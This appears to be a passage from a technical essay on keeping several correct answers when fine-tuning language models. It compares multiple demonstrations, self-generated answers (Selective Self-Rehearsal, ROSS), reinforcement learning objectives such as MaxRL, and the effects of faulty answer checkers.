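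The evidence that GEM and TOFU preserve mistakes is less direct. Lower success per try, slightly less useful answers and more compliance with harmful requests are what we would expect if bad alternatives survived along with good ones. But Self-BLEU and the count of distinct answers include wrong answers as well as right ones. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers alone for ordinary fine-tuning, and doing the same for these losses would show how much of the variety they keep comes from correct answers.

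The average probability of the demonstrations can help a developer choose between DFT and ordinary SFT, but it doesn't show whether the model's own preferences deserve protection. Li, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be confident and wrong. To find out whether this is happening on a particular prompt, a developer needs a second correct answer or a check on the model's answers.

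## What changes when more correct answers are added or the model's own are rewarded?

Adding a second correct answer to the dataset provides information that changing the loss cannot. In the earlier four-answer example, one demonstration of A lowers the logit of the valid alternative B by 0.3. If the dataset shows A and B once each, the average gradient raises B's logit by 0.2. The logit of C, a valid answer that neither demonstration shows, still falls by as much as before.

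Developers can get more answers by collecting more demonstrations. If they can check answers, they can also have the model write its own and train it on those that pass.

### More answers or more prompts

A dataset of fixed size can have many prompts with one answer each or fewer prompts with several. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, analyse this choice by treating the training loss as an estimate of the loss over all possible prompts and answers. With $N$ prompts and $K$ answers to each, the variance of that estimate is

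$$\frac{V_x}{N} + \frac{V_{y \mid x}}{NK}$$

where $V_x$ measures how much the average loss differs between prompts, and $V_{y \mid x}$ how much the loss differs between answers to the same prompt. Extra answers shrink only the second term. If the total number of pairs, $NK$, is fixed, the second term is fixed too, and the first is smallest with one answer per prompt. By this measure, new prompts are always the better purchase when every pair costs the same.

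In practice, answers often cost less than prompts. If a prompt costs $C_p$ and an answer $C_r$, the best number of answers per prompt is

$$K^\star = \sqrt{\frac{V_{y \mid x}}{V_x} \cdot \frac{C_p}{C_r}}$$

If a prompt costs ten times as much as an answer, this comes to 3.3 for a set of competitive programming problems and 1.1 for a set of dialogues. When Amin and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with two answers per prompt instead of one, the loss on unseen reference answers fell by 10.1% on the programming problems and 1.8% on the dialogues. That fits the prediction, but the second answer also doubled the number of training pairs.

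Another experiment compared three ways of making four training pairs per item. One prompt with four different answers gave a loss of 1.622, and four paraphrases of the prompt with a different answer each gave 1.616. Four paraphrases with nearly identical answers gave 1.630, which the paper describes as substantially weaker. But a single pair per item gave 1.691, so the nearly identical answers achieved about four-fifths of the best improvement. Most of the gain seems to come from having more training pairs, whether or not their answers differ.

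The formula describes how precisely a dataset estimates a loss, but finding out which methods a model picks up requires experiments that measure what it can solve. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 300 long mathematical solutions, either one for each of 300 problems or three for each of 100. To find solutions that really differ, they had a language model summarise each one in a few steps, matched every step of the shorter summary to the closest step of the longer one, and averaged the distances. This average is low when one solution is only a more detailed retelling of the other. The table shows results on the hardest level of a competition benchmark.

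| 300 training solutions | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 random problems, one random solution each | 49.3% | 77.4% |
| 100 random problems, three random solutions each | 49.1% | 77.2% |
| 100 random problems, three varied solutions each | 50.9% | 77.4% |
| 100 problems chosen for variety, three random solutions each | 49.8% | 78.4% |
| 100 problems chosen for variety, three varied solutions each | 52.6% | 79.3% |

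The last method beat the first by an average of 2.8 points at pass@16 across three benchmarks. But three random solutions per problem were no better than one, and choosing the problems mattered more at pass@16 than choosing the solutions. The comparison didn't include 300 problems chosen for variety with one solution each, so some of the advantage may come from better problems.

Random solutions helped so little partly because they often took the same approach. Each problem had at least ten candidate solutions, but for 58% of the problems an automated judge found that all of them followed essentially the same strategy. More samples from one source may therefore add answers without adding much answer coverage. Three varied solutions per problem worked best. Using four or five left room for fewer problems, and pass@16 fell slightly.

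Two other comparisons, each with the number of training examples held equal, disagree on whether it is better to cover more problems or to include more examples of each. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) trained a model on 7,408 of its own solutions to GSM8K arithmetic problems before RL. Using 16 approaches to each of 463 problems gave results about 7% better, in relative terms, than using one solution each for a larger set of problems. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) trained models on verified answers to logic problems they could solve only after several tries. Showing 188 problems four times each raised accuracy by 2.9 points, while showing 94 problems eight times each raised it by 2.3.

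I think the two results are compatible. The arithmetic experiment was designed to elicit different approaches to similar problems, so dropping most of the problems may have done little harm. The logic experiment compared numbers of exposures, and another exposure doesn't necessarily add a new method.

Comparisons of dataset size also have to allow for repetition. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), sixteen passes over 3,200 long solutions beat one pass over 51,200. Training on three solutions per problem shows the model each problem three times per pass. This repetition can't explain the gain in Ju and colleagues' table, however, because the random sets of three solutions repeated their problems just as often.

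How developers select answers can also undo the benefit of collecting several. Amin and colleagues compared training on randomly selected answers with training on the answers that a reward model scored highest. The highest-scoring answers produced the model with the highest reward, but also the least variety and the worst fit to the reference answers. Like the strict filter on list-reversal programs, selecting by score can make valid methods rarer, and a larger pool of candidates can strengthen the effect.

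### Keeping the model's own good answers

The car-insurance example came from a study of a cheaper source of second answers, the model itself. In Selective Self-Rehearsal, Gupta and colleagues first have the base model answer every training question. A language model acting as judge then decides whether each answer is as good as the reference. If it is, training uses the model's answer in place of the reference:

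$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSR}} = -\sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{R}} \log \pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{G}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the base model's answer and $y$ is the reference. $\mathcal{R}$ contains the questions the model already answered acceptably, and $\mathcal{G}$ contains the rest.

They tested this on questions that come with a document. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered well when the document contained the answer, but often made something up when it didn't. They wanted to teach the model to decline the unanswerable questions without changing how it handled the others. These are the results after training on MultiDoc2Dial, a set of conversations about documents. MuSiQue is a set of questions that the model didn't train on.

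| | Before training | Ordinary SFT | Selective Self-Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells answerable from unanswerable, MultiDoc2Dial | 63.5% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| Tells answerable from unanswerable, MuSiQue | 69.8% | 71.1% | 73.0% |
| Human rating (0 to 4), MultiDoc2Dial | 2.60 | 3.03 | 2.95 |
| Human rating (0 to 4), MuSiQue | 2.47 | 1.83 | 2.78 |
| Average change on four general benchmarks | | −16.7 points | −2.3 points |

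Ordinary SFT and Selective Self-Rehearsal both taught the new skill, but ordinary SFT reduced performance on other tasks much more. The GSM8K score started at 44.7 and fell by 31 points with ordinary SFT and 5.8 points with Selective Self-Rehearsal. The human ratings cover only 50 questions from each dataset.

The study also reports that answers after ordinary SFT contained fewer of the reference answers' words than those after Selective Self-Rehearsal (48% compared with 64% on MultiDoc2Dial). Extra words don't lower this score, so it favours the base model's longer style. Human raters slightly preferred the SFT answers on the same dataset, so I don't think the lower score shows a loss of quality.

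Selective Self-Rehearsal doesn't add a second answer for each prompt, though. When the model's own answer is already its most likely one, training on it makes that answer even more likely. The tests score one answer per question, so they show that the method limits forgetting but don't measure whether it preserves variety.

### Learning from part of an answer

A model's own answer can reach the right result and still contain steps that shouldn't be imitated. *ROSS* (late September 2026) therefore trains on selected parts of an answer. It uses the many answers that a model writes during RL or on-policy distillation, in which teacher models guide a student model on text the student has written. Developers usually discard these answers once training has moved on.

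The discarded answers may include solutions that the finished model no longer gives reliably. Earlier versions of one model had solved 98 of 100 hard training problems at least once. The finished model could solve 97 of those 98 within 32 tries, but a single try succeeded only 37.7% of the time on average.

The method has four steps:

1. Keep the saved answers that pass an outcome check, such as a match with the known result or a set of program tests.
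2. Have another language model read each one and mark the passages that are correct and useful.
3. Discard any answer from which no valid passage can be recovered.
4. Fine-tune the finished model on the marked passages only, leaving the rest of the answer in place as context.

When an answer includes a correction, removing the mistake from the loss but leaving it in the text lets the model learn how to continue after such a mistake without learning to make it. In one saved solution, for example, the model counted 1,024 cases, noticed that it had overlooked a constraint and corrected the count to 1,007.

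The table gives average scores for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after three kinds of original training.

| Further training | Mathematics RL | Code RL | Distillation (six tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 42.1 | 58.4 |
| More of the original training | 75.4 | 42.3 | 59.2 |
| SFT on every saved answer that passed the check | 76.0 | 40.8 | 57.7 |
| SFT on the reviewed answers, unmasked | 76.3 | 43.0 | 58.5 |
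| SFT on the same answers, masked | 77.0 | 44.2 | 62.2 |

Training on every answer that passed the check made the model worse both on code and after distillation. The last two rows use the same answers, so masking accounts for nearly all of the gain after distillation. The improvement also draws on the reviewer, GLM-5.2, which judged which steps were sound, so the model isn't learning purely from itself. Like the tests of Selective Self-Rehearsal, these scores measure success rather than the variety of successful methods.

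### Rewarding any program that works

RL goes further, because the model keeps writing new answers as it changes and the loss doesn't need a reference answer. *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues, 2018) reports an early and unusually clear test. The network wrote programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid and puts down or picks up markers. For each task, the network saw five pairs of grids and had to write a program that turned the first grid of each pair into the second.

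In one example of program aliasing, two different programs produce the required grid. The first tells the robot to put down a marker, move and turn left, and to repeat this four times. The second has the robot repeat the same three commands until it finds a marker where it stands. If the first program is the reference, likelihood fitting penalises the second.

The researchers first trained the network to maximize the likelihood of reference programs, then continued with reinforcement learning. A program earned a reward of 1 if it was correct on the five visible pairs and a hidden sixth, and 0 otherwise. They did this with a dataset of one million programs and with one of 10,000.

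Their plain version of RL sampled programs from the network, which after likelihood fitting tended to produce the same programs over and over. A second version therefore used beam search, a procedure that keeps the most probable partial programs at each step and so ends with a list of different likely programs. Training then maximised the expected reward over that list, with the probabilities $q$ rescaled to sum to one. A third version maximised the chance that at least one of $C$ programs drawn from the list works:

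$$1 - \Big(\sum_{\text{wrong } y} q(y)\Big)^{C}$$

This training objective is pass@k with $C$ in place of $k$. The results are for the most probable program each network generated.

| Training | Works (1 million) | Identical to reference (1 million) | Works (10,000) | Identical to reference (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood fitting only | 71.9% | 39.9% | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Plain RL | 68.4% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
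| RL over a beam-search list | 75.7% | 8.2% | 25.3% | 17.6% |
| RL for at least one success | 76.2% | 31.3% | 23.7% | 16.3% |
| The same, with a bonus for fast programs | 77.1% | 32.2% | 24.2% | 16.6% |

With the large dataset, RL over a beam-search list produced more working programs than likelihood fitting did, and far fewer copies of the reference. The share of working programs identical to the reference fell from more than half after likelihood fitting to about one in nine after this form of RL, so the network had learned to solve the task in ways its demonstrations didn't show.

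With the small dataset, the shares of working programs and exact copies both doubled, so credit for alternative programs can't fully explain the improvement. RL may have helped mainly by letting the network practise on tasks for which it had seen only one solution.

Plain RL did worse than likelihood fitting on both datasets, and the researchers couldn't get good results from RL without likelihood fitting first. Rewarding any correct answer helped only when the network already wrote some correct programs and training used a varied enough set of them.

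### The likelihood of being correct

Likelihood fitting can also do without a reference. *Maximum likelihood* usually means raising the log-probability of one demonstrated answer, but a developer could instead raise the log of $p(x)$, the total probability of every correct answer to prompt $x$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes this objective and compares it with ordinary expected reward:

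$$\nabla J_{\text{reward}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla p(x)\big], \qquad \nabla J_{\text{likelihood}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p(x)} \nabla p(x)\right]$$

Applied to the four-answer example, where A, B and C are correct and W is wrong, one step of size 1 gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Before | SFT on A | Expected reward | Log-probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.605 | 0.408 | 0.409 |
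| B | 0.300 | 0.184 | 0.303 | 0.303 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.136 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| W | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.090 | 0.088 |

Both reward-based objectives take probability from the wrong answer without taking it from B. On a single prompt they push the model in the same direction, but they weight prompts differently. A prompt that the model answers correctly 1% of the time gets 100 times as much weight under the likelihood objective as under expected reward.

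The model can't add up the probability of every correct answer, so training has to estimate the gradient from samples. The paper starts from the series

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

in which $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ samples all fail. Maximising $\log p$ therefore means improving pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on together, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Expected reward keeps only the first term. Averaging the gradient of the log-probability over the successful samples, instead of over all $N$ samples, gives an unbiased estimate of the first $N$ terms. The resulting method, MaxRL, changes one line of a standard RL program. With 16 samples, the prompt with a 1% success rate has about 15 times the weight it would have under expected reward, instead of the full 100.

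The experiments compare MaxRL with GRPO, a common RL method for reasoning models that divides rewards by their standard deviation for each prompt. On mazes that could have several valid routes, a small model trained by MaxRL with 16 samples per maze did better than one trained by GRPO with 128. In a long run on GSM8K, a 360-million-parameter language model improved faster at first under GRPO, but MaxRL overtook GRPO after about 30 passes through the training data, and pass@k fell much less under MaxRL.

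The researchers then trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL raised pass@k above both the base model and the GRPO model in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same success rate.

Pass@k doesn't show whether the model uses more methods on each problem, and the objective contains no preference for doing so.

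### Answers that never earn a reward

If every sample for a prompt fails, the model learns nothing from that prompt under either MaxRL or expected-reward training, so both methods still depend on how much probability the base model gives to correct answers.

RL can make a model less likely to solve problems it has not yet solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* compared RL runs on mathematics questions with the same number of samples from the unchanged base model. RL solved new training questions faster at first, but the base model eventually solved more of them at least once.

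When none of the model's sampled answers to a question is correct, there is no reward to learn from, so the narrowing of its answers to that question must come from training on other questions. This can happen because the model uses the same parameters for every question, which is also how refusals spread to harmless prompts. As the model becomes more certain on questions it can solve, its guesses on the rest become less varied before any of them has been correct.

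Demonstrations can help a model reach its first correct answer to a problem. *CoScale-RL* (2026) trains a model on correct solutions written by a stronger model, using between one and ten per problem as needed, until the model solves the problem at least once in 16 tries. Extra demonstrations and RL are complements here, because the demonstrations make the model likely enough to produce a correct answer that RL can reward.

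### Several correct answers, one favourite

Rewarding correctness doesn't preserve the proportions among correct answers. In the table above, A gains more than B because the gradient on a correct answer is proportional to its current probability. With exact gradients and small steps, A's share of the correct answers rises from 44% to about 54% by the time W has fallen to 1%. The effect can be stronger with few samples, because a rare correct answer may not appear and then loses probability to those that do. The usual penalty for moving away from a reference model counteracts this.

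Bunel and colleagues observed this narrowing. RL over a beam-search list solved more tasks than likelihood fitting when only the most probable program counted, but when any of the 50 most probable programs could count, likelihood fitting solved 86.4% and RL 83.5%. After RL, the top programs were nearly all versions of one program, with additions such as a left turn followed by a right turn. Training for at least one success recovered most of the difference, reaching 85.9%.

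The evidence from Song and colleagues is less direct because they counted different final answers. A mathematics question usually has only one correct final answer, so their count doesn't show whether a model has stopped using one of two valid methods. Their remedy adds a bonus for final answers the model has rarely given, or a penalty for repeating answers within a batch. This can help the model find a correct answer, but it doesn't reward a second way of reaching that answer.

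A developer who wants several methods has to ask for them in the training signal. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, do this for models that act in games and online shops. They return to a point partway through a successful attempt, have a stronger model try different actions from there, and record which attempts succeed. Training then ranks successful actions above failed ones, as DPO does, but also sets a target for the proportions among the successful ones:

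$$q(j) \propto q_{\text{ref}}(j)^{\alpha}$$

where $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's distribution over the successful actions. An $\alpha$ of 1 keeps its proportions and an $\alpha$ of 0 makes all successful actions equally likely. At the published setting of 0.5, proportions of 44, 33 and 22% become about 39, 34 and 27%.

Ko and colleagues measure variety by grouping successful attempts by strategy and dividing the number of groups by the total number of attempts, so failures and repeats both lower the score. They report that their method had the highest success rate and the greatest variety of successful strategies among the methods they compared. Adding the branches to ordinary DPO raised success by 8 points on one of the games but had a mixed effect on the variety of successful strategies there, so collecting the branches wasn't enough by itself.

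### When the check is wrong

A checker decides which answers count as valid, so its errors become part of the objective. Suppose the checker in the four-answer example accepts W, which is wrong, and rejects C, which is valid. One expected-reward step of size 1 then raises W's logit by 0.02 and lowers C's by 0.16. More samples would give a more precise estimate of this objective but would not correct the checker's errors.

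Tests on examples are especially likely to accept wrong answers. The two Karel programs earn the same reward on the grids that Bunel and colleagues show, but they behave differently if a marker already lies on the robot's path. If the user wanted four repetitions whatever the grid contains, the second program is wrong, and testing on those grids can't detect the error. The hidden sixth pair of grids makes such cases less common but doesn't rule them out.

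Checking only the final answer, as is usual for reasoning tasks, has the same weakness. *ROSS* rejects some answers that reach the right result by an invalid derivation, and its comparison of all passing answers with reviewed ones suggests that the final-answer check lets through material that is harmful to imitate. But the review also removes merely redundant steps, among other changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the harm from accepting invalid derivations.

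Checkers can also reject valid answers. A judge that compares answers with a reference may mark one down for using a different method, which brings back the penalty that the extra answers were meant to remove. In Selective Self-Rehearsal, such an error only means that the model trains on the reference instead of its own answer, but in RL, each error teaches the model to avoid the valid answer it gave.
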